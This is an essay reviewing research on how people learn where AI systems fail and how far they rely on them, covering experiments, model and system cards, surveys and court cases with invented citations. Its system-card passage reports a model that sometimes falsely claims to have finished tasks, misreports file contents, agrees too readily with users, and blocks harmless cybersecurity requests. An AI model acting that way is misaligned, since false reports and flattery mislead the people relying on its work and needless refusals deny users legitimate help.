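Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found no significant difference between how much errors on easy tasks and errors on hard tasks reduced reliance. They had expected errors on easy tasks to reduce it more. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts to produce ten diagrams from written prompts. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, which were the simplest ones for some participants and the most complex for others.

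Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each diagram it produced successfully. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Because their bids didn't affect the price, participants did best by bidding exactly what they thought the chance was worth.

The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.161). Errors on easy diagrams did significantly lower how useful participants said they expected AI to be to them (p = 0.036).

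To explain this, Anthis and colleagues distinguish between how well a frontier aligns with users' expectations and how clearly users see it. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but this surprises nobody, so its abilities are both aligned with expectations and clear. Users don't expect a tool to fail on simple diagrams, but they may still rely on it sensibly if they can see the pattern in its failures.

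In this experiment, the pattern was easy to see in both groups because the errors were all at one end of the range and the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty. Anthis and colleagues suggest testing their explanation with errors that are harder to spot, such as ones that depend on unusual characters in a diagram's labels. They expect a lack of clarity to reduce reliance more than a lack of alignment would.

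### Why the two results may not conflict

The effect Anthis and colleagues were looking for may have been too small for them to detect. In the mathematics experiment, a failure on an easy question lowered expectations by only about 5 percentage points more than a failure on a hard one. With a reward of 50 cents, 5 points are worth 2.5 cents. The bidding study had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 5 cents, and its results do not rule out a difference of 3 or 4 cents.

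Bids were also an imprecise measure of what participants had learned. If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, their bids should have fallen from 45 cents after one error to 25 cents after five. They actually fell from 27 cents to 21. Participants had to write their own prompts, so some may have bid low because they doubted their own skill.

Another possible explanation is that projection had two opposite effects. Participants who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams also saw it succeed on complex ones, whereas participants in the mathematics experiment revised their beliefs after a single answer. If people judge AI as they judge students, seeing the tool succeed on complex diagrams could offset the effect of seeing it fail on simple ones.

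The Rasch model, a standard formula for scoring exams, shows how this could happen. It gives the chance that someone with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* as:

chance of success = *e*^(*θ* − *δ*) ÷ (1 + *e*^(*θ* − *δ*))

Under this formula, if we have only one result for a student, failing an easy task lowers the estimate of their ability more than failing a hard one. But when all students take the same test, the estimate depends only on how many tasks they solved, not on which ones. A participant who judged the tool by this formula would bid the same whether its three errors were on easy or hard diagrams, so finding no difference in bids is weak evidence against projection.

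The demonstration diagrams may also have varied less in difficulty than Dreyfuss and Raux's questions. The diagrams had three to seven boxes, and people could probably draw any of them. The questions ranged from some that nearly every adult solved to others that only about one in eight did.

People may also have become used to strange AI errors since 2023, when Dreyfuss and Raux ran their mathematics experiment. Among participants in the bidding study who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five errors on easy diagrams bid significantly less than those who saw five on hard ones. People who followed AI more closely showed no such difference. Anthis and colleagues did not plan this comparison, so it needs to be repeated.

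### Expecting an AI's abilities to rise and fall together

Users may also generalize too broadly across subjects. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, asked 203 online workers to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either an AI or another person. The researchers chose AI systems that were about as accurate as the human partners in each subject.

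Two thirds of the participants saw their partner's real score after each estimate. The other third expected an AI to beat them by an average of 3.0 points out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Participants who saw the scores changed their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that.

Participants learned something about each partner's strengths, but they expected an AI's scores in different subjects to be much more closely related than a person's. The actual scores were related to a similar degree for both. After seeing a weak AI's first results, participants lowered their estimates for all four subjects, including mathematics and video games, where they had already underestimated it. By the final round, their estimates still clustered around its overall average.

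This complicates the idea that people judge AI as if it were human, because here they expected it to be more uniform than a human. It also seems to conflict with the survey by Vafa and colleagues, in which most answers did not change people's beliefs about another question. The amount of evidence may explain the difference, since a score on 12 questions is a better reason to revise an opinion than a single answer.

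If users think this way, a partial list of failures could make them more careful about unlisted inputs. A user who reads that a chatbot is bad at counting objects may conclude that it is worse at everything. That would counteract any reassurance users take from what the list leaves out, but they might also rely too little on the chatbot for tasks it does well. No experiment has measured which effect is stronger.

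### Predicting choices that have no right answer

When people ask an AI to make a decision for them, they may also project their own preferences onto it. In a study by He and colleagues, participants made economic choices, for example about taking risks or sharing money, and then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Participants' predictions were also strongly correlated with their own choices.

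The researchers found no evidence that people with more experience of such systems made better predictions. They compared people who already differed in experience, so the result can't show how practice would affect any one person's predictions.

He and colleagues also show mathematically that making an AI's choices better can leave such users worse off. Suppose the harm from an AI's choice is the square of its distance from what the user wants, and the user sees only half of that distance. Deciding without the AI takes effort that is as bad for the user as a harm of 2. If the distance is 3, the user expects a harm of 2.25 (1.5²) and decides alone. If developers reduce the distance to 2, the user expects a harm of only 1 and delegates the decision, but the actual harm is 4. As in the calculus example, the user is worse off with the better system because they delegate a decision they should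 have made themselves.

### Seeing errors without seeing the pattern

Drivers learned about the limits they encountered from regular feedback, but such feedback may not be enough when the pattern is less obvious. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 58 volunteers on Stall Catchers, a website where people help Alzheimer's research by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and deciding whether the blood is flowing or has stalled.

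The researchers added a simulated assistant that judged 75% of the videos correctly. Volunteers judged 40 videos with its advice, learning the correct answer after each one, and then judged another 40 without feedback. The assistant made ten errors in each block. For one group, it called five stalled vessels flowing and five flowing vessels stalled. For the other two groups, nine of the ten errors were of the same kind.

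At the end, 72% of survey respondents did not know or were unsure what kinds of error the assistant made. Most guessed that it made both kinds equally often, whichever assistant they had used. In the two groups whose assistant made one kind of error more often, only 9 of the 33 respondents identified that kind, while 21 thought both kinds were equally common.

Volunteers' average rating of the assistant's performance also rose from 2.45 to 3.32 out of 5 once the feedback stopped, although its accuracy had not changed. No comparison group kept getting feedback, so the rise could be due to familiarity. But we would also expect it if people judge an assistant by the errors they notice.

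Volunteers could still benefit from the assistant without knowing its weaknesses. Those with intermediate skill improved most, from 70% to 80% accuracy, when the assistant's usual error was to call a flowing vessel stalled. That group had only eight people, but the researchers plausibly suggest that volunteers could see when this assistant was wrong because they were already good at recognising flowing vessels. They were worse at spotting stalls, which the assistant rarely missed.

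## Experiments with inputs and groups the data covers poorly

In most of the experiments so far, people worked with the same kinds of input throughout. In real use, the inputs can change, for example when a court starts to hear younger defendants or a hospital buys a different scanner. If the AI's training data contained nothing like the new inputs, users have to notice the change and decide whether to keep following the AI's advice.

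### Defendants too young for the training data

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, created gaps of this kind on purpose. They trained one simple model to predict whether a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or miss a court date, using only data on defendants aged 25 or over. A second model predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years and was trained only on those aged 26 or over. A third used short online biographies to predict whether a person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor, and was trained only on biographies of at least 281 characters.

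For each task, the researchers recruited 1,296 online workers and split them at random into six groups. One group worked without AI. Two practised with the AI's explanations but took the test alone, and three also saw the AI's answers during the test. Everyone judged ten cases similar to the model's training data and ten that differed from it.

Participants could see a defendant's age or the length of a biography, but the procedure included no warning that the AI had not been trained on such cases. The table compares the AI with people who had no help.

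| Task | Covered cases: person alone | Covered cases: AI | Missing cases: person alone | Missing cases: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the terms of release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

In the two crime tasks, the AI was not much more accurate for young defendants than random guessing (50%). People agreed with it about 10 percentage points less often for those defendants than for older ones. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that people recognised the AI was more likely to be wrong.

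That reading is doubtful, because "agreement" in this study means giving the same answer as the AI, whether or not the participant has seen it. Agreement also fell in the group that worked without any AI, which can't have sensed a weakness in the model. The model may have applied rules learned from older defendants to young ones, and so reached answers that people would not have given on their own. In the reoffending task, only one of the three groups that saw the AI's answers agreed with it significantly less often for young defendants.

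Comparing people who saw the AI's answers with people who didn't gives a better measure of reliance. In all three tasks, most of these comparisons show that seeing the AI's answers made people more likely to give the same wrong answer on the kind of case missing from its data, so they did over-rely on it there. It is unclear whether they over-relied less on these cases than on covered ones, because the researchers tested the two kinds separately.

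People showed little extra caution with short biographies. They accepted the AI's wrong answers about as often as they did for long biographies, and they accepted its right answers more often. The researchers suggest that a short text leaves readers unsure, so they turn to the AI. But people working alone were more accurate on the short biographies than on the long ones, so any extra doubt would have been unjustified.

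### What a warning about the gap would have done

If the researchers had told participants about the missing cases and everyone had ignored the AI on those cases, accuracy on young defendants in the pretrial release task would have been 55.9%. Someone who accepted every AI answer would have scored 55.0%, so the warning, though true, would have been almost useless.

The AI was less accurate on short biographies than on long ones, but it was still right 76.6% of the time, while people alone were right 68.4% of the time. As with the B questions in the worked example, people who stopped using the AI for short biographies would have given fewer right answers, here about eight fewer in every hundred.

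Some gaps hardly affect accuracy. Liu and colleagues also tried splitting the data by gender, and the model's accuracy on the two sides differed by only 1 point for defendants and 3 points for biographies. They dropped the gender split because they wanted a large difference, and they chose the age and length limits for the same reason. Their results therefore describe gaps that affect accuracy more than most.

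Whether to rely on an AI in a language it handles less well also depends on the alternatives. A Swahili speaker knows which language she is typing in, so she can notice that kind of gap without help. But learning that a chatbot is less accurate in Swahili than in English isn't enough reason for her to stop using it in Swahili, unless she reads English well enough to switch. The weaker answers may still be the best she can get if she would otherwise have to guess, but they may not be if she can ask a nurse or a lawyer.

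### Signs that users can and cannot see

Age, length and language are visible to the user, but many gaps are not. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* describes a model for predicting hip fractures that relied on which scanner and technician had produced the X-ray. A doctor looking at the image may know neither. The supplement advises hospitals to ask whether new devices are supplying data to a model, and to give frontline staff a way to report suspicions. These steps make the hospital, which knows when it bought a scanner, responsible for detecting such gaps.

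Explanations of individual answers may also give users clues. Some of Liu and colleagues' participants could change a defendant's age, race or criminal record on the screen and watch the prediction change, so they could explore how the AI treated young people. They accepted no fewer wrong answers than participants with fixed explanations, but they found the AI's help more useful in the crime tasks. In the pretrial release task, they also named age more often, and previous convictions less often, as a reason for their own decisions, although convictions better predicted what defendants went on to do.

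*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* describes a better result for members of the public reading radiology reports. When readers and the AI had both been wrong, seeing the AI's explanation moved readers towards the right prediction. The study concludes that explanations can improve decisions even when a model has learned from a small dataset. The tasks may account for the difference. A radiology report contains the evidence, so a reader can check an explanation against it. Liu and colleagues described each defendant with seven facts, and participants in a pilot said that crucial information was missing.

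Telling users that the AI is unsure of an answer may not be enough either. *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020), a study of 175 adults, found that people trusted wrong recommendations even when they had information that the system was not confident. This finding matters most for systems that can detect unfamiliar inputs and lower their confidence in response.

*Warnings and Endorsements* proposes more specifically that people correct an AI's numerical predictions by similar amounts on all inputs, although they should make larger corrections on inputs unlike the training data.

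Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that when people get little feedback on a model's performance, their reliance on it depends on how often it agrees with them on tasks where they feel confident. If the model's data covers those tasks well but others poorly, this agreement may lead users to trust it on the others too.

### A balanced AI that widened the gap between patients

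Audits have found that AI systems for diagnosing skin disease often make more errors on dark skin. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when doctors use an AI whose accuracy is similar for all skin tones. This AI named the right disease 47% of the time.

The participants included 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians, and the full experiment drew doctors from 39 countries. They saw photographs of skin diseases, about a third of which showed dark skin, and listed up to three possible diagnoses for each. If the AI's diagnosis differed from theirs, they saw it as a suggestion and could make it their leading diagnosis, add it to their list or ignore it. They knew that the AI was imperfect but not how accurate it was, and they learned the correct diagnosis after each photograph.

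Without AI, the dermatologists' lists included the right disease for 38% of photographs and the primary-care physicians' lists for 19%. A single photograph gives much less information than an examination, so these figures don't show how often doctors are wrong in the clinic. Across all participants, accuracy was 4 percentage points lower for dark skin than for light skin.

On the eight main diseases, the AI raised the accuracy of dermatologists' leading diagnoses from 27% to 36%, and of primary-care physicians' from 13% to 22%. But among primary-care physicians, it also widened the accuracy gap between light and dark skin by 5 percentage points (p = 0.008). These figures imply that their diagnoses improved for both groups of patients, but less for those with dark skin. Among dermatologists, the gap did not widen significantly.

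The gap that mattered in this experiment was in the doctors' experience. Primary-care physicians who said that all or most of their patients were white were 7 points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. Groh and colleagues suggest that the AI prompted doctors to consider diseases they could not rule out, and that generalists knew less about which diseases to rule out on dark skin. A dataset audit would have found nothing wrong with this AI, and a statement that it was equally accurate for everyone would have been true.

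The main results don't show whether primary-care physicians rejected more correct suggestions or accepted more wrong ones for dark skin. Overall, dermatologists and primary-care physicians each replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. When all three of their own diagnoses were wrong, dermatologists made the wrong suggestion their leading diagnosis in 10% of cases and primary-care physicians in 14%. Replacing one wrong diagnosis with another doesn't lower measured accuracy, but a patient might receive a different wrong treatment.

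Doctors had little chance of discovering a difference between skin tones for themselves, because the analysis covers ten photographs per doctor, of which about three would have shown dark skin. Screen layout also affected accuracy. When the researchers moved the button for adopting the AI's suggestion as the leading diagnosis from the top of the list to the bottom, the accuracy of leading diagnoses was 7 points lower for primary-care physicians and 12 points lower for dermatologists.

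### Skewed photographs that few people questioned

If users can't infer a gap in the training data from the AI's answers, developers could show them the data. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (Chen, Jang and Sundar, 2025) tested whether people would notice a problem from the data. Across three experiments, 769 people looked at sample training photographs for a mock system that recognised emotions in faces.

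Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes three experiments. In the first, the happy faces in the training data were mostly white and the sad ones mostly Black, so a system could learn to use race as a clue to emotion, much as the lung program appeared to use chest drains. The second tested data that covered racial groups poorly, for instance by showing only white faces for both emotions. The third compared these sets with versions that swapped the races and with a set in which race and emotion were unrelated. It recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants.

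The skew was artificial but visible on the screen, yet most participants reported no bias. Black participants were more likely to report it than white participants, and often only when the unhappy faces were Black. Participants in general began to suspect bias when they saw the system classify white faces correctly and Black faces wrongly.

The researchers conclude that people failed to see the pattern, but they asked whether the AI treated every racial group equally. Someone who noticed that all the faces were white, but didn't realise that this could make the system worse at reading Black faces, would have given the same answer as someone who noticed nothing. Training users to spot skewed samples would help only those who noticed nothing, while the others need to learn how a gap in the data can cause errors.

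Some information about the data can reassure people without good reason. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) reports an experiment with 597 people in which signs of racial diversity among the photographs, or among the people who labelled them, raised expectations of fairness and, with them, trust. A diverse sample is some evidence that the data covers different groups, but diversity among the labellers is much weaker evidence, because a diverse team can label photographs that show only white faces.

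### Charts that point out the problem

Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, got a more encouraging response with a different format. They used questions and answers to explain how developers had collected the training data, whom it included and what problems it had, and added bar charts that broke it down by categories such as race and country. Twenty-seven people, from beginners to those with machine-learning experience, read these descriptions for four fictional systems. The data for a bail system and a facial-expression system had obvious faults, such as small samples and unbalanced groups, while the data for a university admissions system and a speech system were fairly balanced.

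Participants had less trust in the systems with faulty data, giving them a median score of 26.5 on a scale from 6 to 42, compared with 31 for the other systems. They also rated the systems with faulty data as less fair. Experience with machine learning made no significant difference. One participant reasoned that an applicant from India should doubt an admissions system if only 1% of its data came from Indians. Chen, Jang and Sundar's participants seldom made this inference.

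The format probably explains much of the contrast. Readers of a bar chart don't have to count for themselves, and the descriptions of the faulty data included explicit mentions of earlier problems. The researchers also asked participants to study the descriptions, which few customers would do unprompted. Participants said they wanted such information mainly for high-stakes decisions, and most saw no need for it with advertisements or video recommendations.

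The ratings are weak evidence that the descriptions lowered trust, because the faulty data always belonged to the same two systems. People may trust an algorithm that recommends bail less than one that recognises voices, whatever its training data. Also, no group rated the systems without a description. In interviews, all 27 interviewees said that the descriptions affected their trust, but five said that merely having a description made the system more trustworthy, much as some readers took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty.

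The study also didn't measure reliance. Participants never had to accept or reject an answer, and a description of the data doesn't show which answers to doubt. Anik and Bunt (2026) have since warned in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* that explanations can score well on the usual measures and still give people an inflated sense of understanding, which could lead to inappropriate reliance. They propose labels that state what an explanation is not meant to show.

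### Distrust of data when the answers are right

A machine-learning expert in Anik and Bunt's preliminary interviews raised the opposite worry, that if a description has a section on problems, people will always say the dataset doesn't work, even if the system is fair. Liu and colleagues' gender split shows how this could happen. Training a model on only one gender made almost no difference to accuracy, while training only on people over 25 made a large difference. Yet a chart showing the missing gender would look at least as alarming as one showing the missing age group. Readers can't tell from the charts alone which gaps affect accuracy, so developers would need to publish test results for the missing group as well.

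*Is this AI trained on Credible Data?* (Chen and Sundar, 2023) comes closest to testing whether information about faulty data makes people distrust correct answers. Its 430 participants saw a sample of labelled photographs from another mock emotion reader. About half of them saw only correct labels, while the rest saw a sample in which half of the labels were wrong, with happy faces marked as sad and sad faces as happy. Some participants then saw the system classify four faces correctly, some saw it get two white faces right and two Black faces wrong, and the rest saw no results.

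Even among people who saw the system give four correct answers, those who had seen the bad labels were less willing to act on its judgements. The researchers attribute a difference of about 1.8 to 2.3 points on a seven-point scale to how credible people found the data. Their caution wasn't clearly a mistake, because four answers are little evidence and a real system trained on such labels would deserve suspicion. Participants only rated their willingness and had no decision to make.

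Among people who saw the system misread both Black faces, seeing correct labels no longer significantly raised confidence in its competence, but it still made them more willing to act on its judgements, by about 1.4 to 1.8 points. Accurate labels show that somebody sorted the photographs carefully, but they don't show that the photographs included enough Black faces. A user who takes them as general reassurance may therefore over-rely on the system for the people it serves worst.

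## Documents, surveys and incidents outside the laboratory

In the experiments so far, researchers chose what people read about an AI system and made sure they saw it. Outside the laboratory, developers decide what to publish, and users have to find, understand and remember it.

### What developers write about limitations

The standard document is the model card, which describes a model's training, testing, purpose and limitations. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined the cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In October 2022, 32,111 of the site's 74,970 models (43%) had a card, and these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

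| Section of the card | Filled in, all cards | Filled in, 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |

The limitations section of a model card may not describe any failures. Only 27.2% of these sections discussed the limits of the model itself, which implies that fewer than 5% of all cards did so under that heading. Some of those limits were technical, such as the longest text a model accepts. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer. A disclaimer such as "not intended for production" discourages a use but does not identify which inputs cause errors. Evaluation sections usually gave one score for a whole test set, which can hide high error rates in small groups.

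Liang and colleagues searched for sections by keyword, so they may have missed limitations under other headings, and they collected their data before ChatGPT was released. But *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes a similar pattern in 100 more recent cards from the same site. Over 90% covered the model's architecture and test scores. Many mentioned limitations, but few described them in depth. Such audits count the topics a card covers and do not check whether its statements are true. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) applies a stricter standard for what a card should mention by comparing ten cards with guidelines on AI ethics, but it does not test whether the cards match the models' actual errors.

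By one measure, the companies behind the best-known models also disclose less than they used to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. New questions and newly added companies may explain part of the fall, but the researchers also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they once shared.

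The index no longer scores limitations separately. Earlier editions had a group of questions on limitations, and also covered whether laypeople could understand a company's account of risks. The 2025 edition merges limitations into five questions about risks, which cover whether a company discloses the risks it considered, its own tests for them, and any testing by outsiders. A company could apparently satisfy all five questions as worded by discussing weapons and cyberattacks, without mentioning that its model miscounts objects.

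### What a user could learn from a system card

A system card is a longer document that some AI companies publish with a major model. It covers safety tests and safeguards as well as abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, has about 210 pages. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards, and Fable is the public version.

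A patient reader could learn about several everyday failures. The model sometimes gives a wrong answer to a factual question instead of declining. It can claim to have finished a task when it hasn't, misreport what a file contains, agree with users too readily, or leave out something important. Its safeguards also block some harmless cybersecurity requests.

Anthropic describes most of these failures by comparison with earlier models. For example, it reports that the new model makes fewer false claims of having completed a task. It also reports that the model declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, so it gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. These comparisons are more useful to someone choosing between models than to someone deciding whether to check a particular answer.

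The factual test covered 41 topics, and the model could not search the web. Anthropic subtracted the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones, counting refusals as zero, and got a net score of 0.57. A model could get that score by answering 57% of the questions correctly and declining the rest, or by getting 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong. A second chart separates right answers, wrong answers and refusals. Neither chart divides the results by topic, so readers can't tell from them which subjects need the most checking.

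The card also states that "output quality varies by language". That is true and relevant to a Swahili speaker, but the sentence doesn't name the weaker languages, and results on two multilingual tests appear almost 190 pages later. The shopkeeper would find no better guidance, because none of the titles of the four tests in the card's section on images and computer use suggests counting everyday objects in a photograph.

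The card devotes two pages to factual errors. Much of the rest concerns weapons, cyberattacks, agent behaviour and the model's welfare. These subjects may deserve the space, but they matter more to regulators and security specialists than to someone drafting a letter. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, opens with a similar list. The summary's most useful statement for ordinary users may be that the model rarely refused harmless requests.

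Customers are more likely to see the launch announcement, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), which lists improvements such as the model's success in 39 of 40 attempts to speed up a web application. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, a guide for programmers, explains how the model's behaviour differs from its predecessor's on matters such as complex images and unattended tasks, and how to write instructions that allow for the differences.

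### The notice in the chat window, and who reads either

Notices in chat windows, by contrast, are very brief. In early 2023, ChatGPT's start screen listed three limitations, including that it "may occasionally generate incorrect information". OpenAI later replaced the list with a single line asking users to check important information.

Users see such a notice when they need it, but like other general warnings, it gives them no reason to check one answer more carefully than another. A system card contains some of the missing detail, but users have to look for it in advance and work out how it applies to their question.

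There is little evidence on who reads model documentation. The closest study of model cards is by Liang and colleagues, who added detailed cards of about 600 words each to 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none. They compared the change in downloads between the three weeks before and the three weeks after with the change for 92 similar models, and found a moderate increase. Better documentation may attract developers, but downloads don't show whether anyone read the section on limitations, or used the model less where it was weak.

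At least some specialists read system cards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's November card section by section. Mowshowitz explains that he concentrates on what is new because he has reviewed many of these documents. Ordinary users may learn about a card mainly through such reviews. If so, they see only what a reviewer has selected from an already selective document, and a reviewer looking for news would tend to leave out a weakness that persists from one model to the next.

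### How failure descriptions age

Even a user who understood one card thoroughly would soon need to read another. Anthropic issued the Fable 5.1 card on September 1 and the Opus 5.5 card on September 22, and Mowshowitz was reviewing the Fable 5.2 card by November 11.

A new model can do harm even if it is more accurate, because users rely on what they learned about the old one. Bansal and colleagues tested this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), using the same assembly-line game with Marvin. They measure how far an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

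compatibility = (inputs that both models get right) ÷ (inputs that the old model got right)

A score of 1 means the new model makes no mistakes on inputs the old one handled correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model is right on 80 of 100 objects and a player has learned exactly which ones. The new model is right on 85, but it fails on 10 of the original 80, so its compatibility score is 70 ÷ 80, or 0.875. The game pays 4 cents for accepting a right answer and deducts 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, so the update costs the player money until they learn the new error boundary.

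| | Old model | New model, old habits | New model, new boundary learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80 | 70 | 85 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Earnings | $3.20 | $1.20 | $3.40 |

The player with old habits accepts 10 wrong answers on objects they thought were safe and rejects 15 right answers on objects where the old model failed.

The same kind of loss appeared in the experiment. When an update made Marvin, the AI model, more accurate but broke players' expectations, teams did worse than they would have with no update. Updates compatible with those expectations improved their results. Players could recover because they got feedback after every round, but chatbot users may not find out that the chatbot has become unreliable on a familiar kind of question until an error causes trouble.

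Developers can reduce the problem by penalising a new model during training for mistakes on examples that the old one got right, though this usually reduces accuracy somewhat. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), Martinez, Gal and colleagues tried tailoring updates to individual users. In some cases this improved the balance between accuracy and compatibility, by about 20% on average and up to 300% for certain users.

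Compatibility protects users from new over-reliance, but it doesn't reduce existing under-reliance. Suppose the new model in the example keeps all 80 of the old model's right answers and adds five. A player who keeps the habits they learned with the old model still earns $3.20, because they reject the five new right answers.

Old failure descriptions can have this effect long after they stop being true. In early 2023, ChatGPT's start screen also warned, accurately, that the system had limited knowledge of events after 2021. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for Fable 5.1, so someone who still applied the old warning to chatbots in general would reject good answers about more than four years of events. Every model's training data still ends at some date, but the date in the description has to be updated for each model.

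Measured error rates also go out of date, and readers may have more trouble noticing. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives a rate of 17% to 33% for invented or false material in the output of legal research tools that look up real documents before answering. The figure comes from a 2025 journal article by Magesh and colleagues, who first circulated their results in 2024. The tests were about two years old when the library repeated the figure in the present tense in June 2026. Lawyers who treat it as current may check too much or too little, depending on how their tool has changed.

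### What surveys ask about AI errors

Survey questions are usually too general to show whether people still hold outdated beliefs. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

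The first figure does not measure over-reliance, because an unchecked answer may be right or may matter too little to be worth the time to check. The second can miss mistakes that nobody noticed or traced to the AI. Neither question covered which kinds of task people expected AI to get wrong.

In a survey for the BBC published in October 2025, just over a third of UK adults said they trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, as did almost half of those under 35. That month, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union also published a test in which journalists from 22 broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers from AI assistants to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources.

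Together, the two results suggest that many people expect better answers about news than they get. They don't show that the people who trusted AI were the ones who accepted bad answers. The survey measured trust in AI in general, while the test covered particular assistants, and respondents may have had a different system or an easier text in mind. To measure a mental model, researchers would have to show people specific questions and ask which ones a named system would get right, as Dreyfuss and Raux did with school mathematics.

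*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that 96% of summer associates, mostly law students working at law firms, said in 2026 that they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. It also cites a survey in which many law students worried about relying on AI.

### Invented citations in court

*Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, was an early and very public warning to lawyers that ChatGPT can invent court decisions. Two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six invented decisions. The lawyer who had used ChatGPT for the research stated under oath in 2023 that he was "unaware of the possibility that its content could be false".

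If that is true, the notice on the start screen had not informed him. But he made the statement while facing punishment, and ignorance cannot explain everything the lawyers did. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions about material fabricated by AI, records that they first stood by the citations when the other side challenged them, and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000, based on both the original mistake and their failure to correct the record.

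The story spread around the world, and the programmer Simon Willison hoped it would "inoculate" lawyers and other professionals against similar mistakes. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive.

Charlotin's database has since grown from 160 cases in July 2025, according to a headline that month, to 1,455 by May 17, 2026. Vaquill, a company that writes about legal AI, found 2,184 cases on the page in October, 1,492 of them from the United States. Additions between May and October averaged five cases a day, although some may be older decisions that were discovered late.

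These figures do not estimate how often lawyers over-rely on AI. Charlotin includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, with a few exceptions at his discretion. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) also counts suspected cases, which brought its UK total to 100 in October 2026. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). One involved a police officer who had asked Microsoft's Copilot to make a victim's statement as moving as possible. That is a misuse of AI, but it doesn't show a false belief about where AI errs.

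All of the counts also over-represent failures that are easy to prove. An opponent who searches for a cited case and can't find it has strong evidence of an error, while a slightly wrong description of a real case can pass unnoticed.

### Why a famous failure kept happening

Publicity may have made some lawyers more careful without reducing the total number of filings with invented citations. If people use AI for ten times as many filings and the share with invented citations halves, courts will still see five times as many of these filings. Judges and opposing parties have also learned to look for invented citations.

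Many of the people involved may never have heard the warning. According to Hicks, most cases in the database concern people who represent themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer. Their only alternative to a chatbot may be no legal help at all, so using one may be reasonable, but it is a mistake to submit its citations without looking them up.

Others may know about the failure without recognising that it applies. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) describes a November 2026 Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent in the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer to an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation unsatisfactory. A lawyer who has learned not to trust chatbots for citations may not think of that warning when a similar answer appears above search results.

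The usual description of the failure is also too narrow. In a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, the defendants pointed out invented quotations and false statements of law in the other side's brief. The opposing lawyer admitted revising the brief with an AI tool without checking the citations, and filed a corrected version the next day. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases in place. The lawyer had addressed only the best-known kind of error. Charlotin's entry for *Mata v. Avianca* itself lists seven misrepresented cases in addition to the invented ones.

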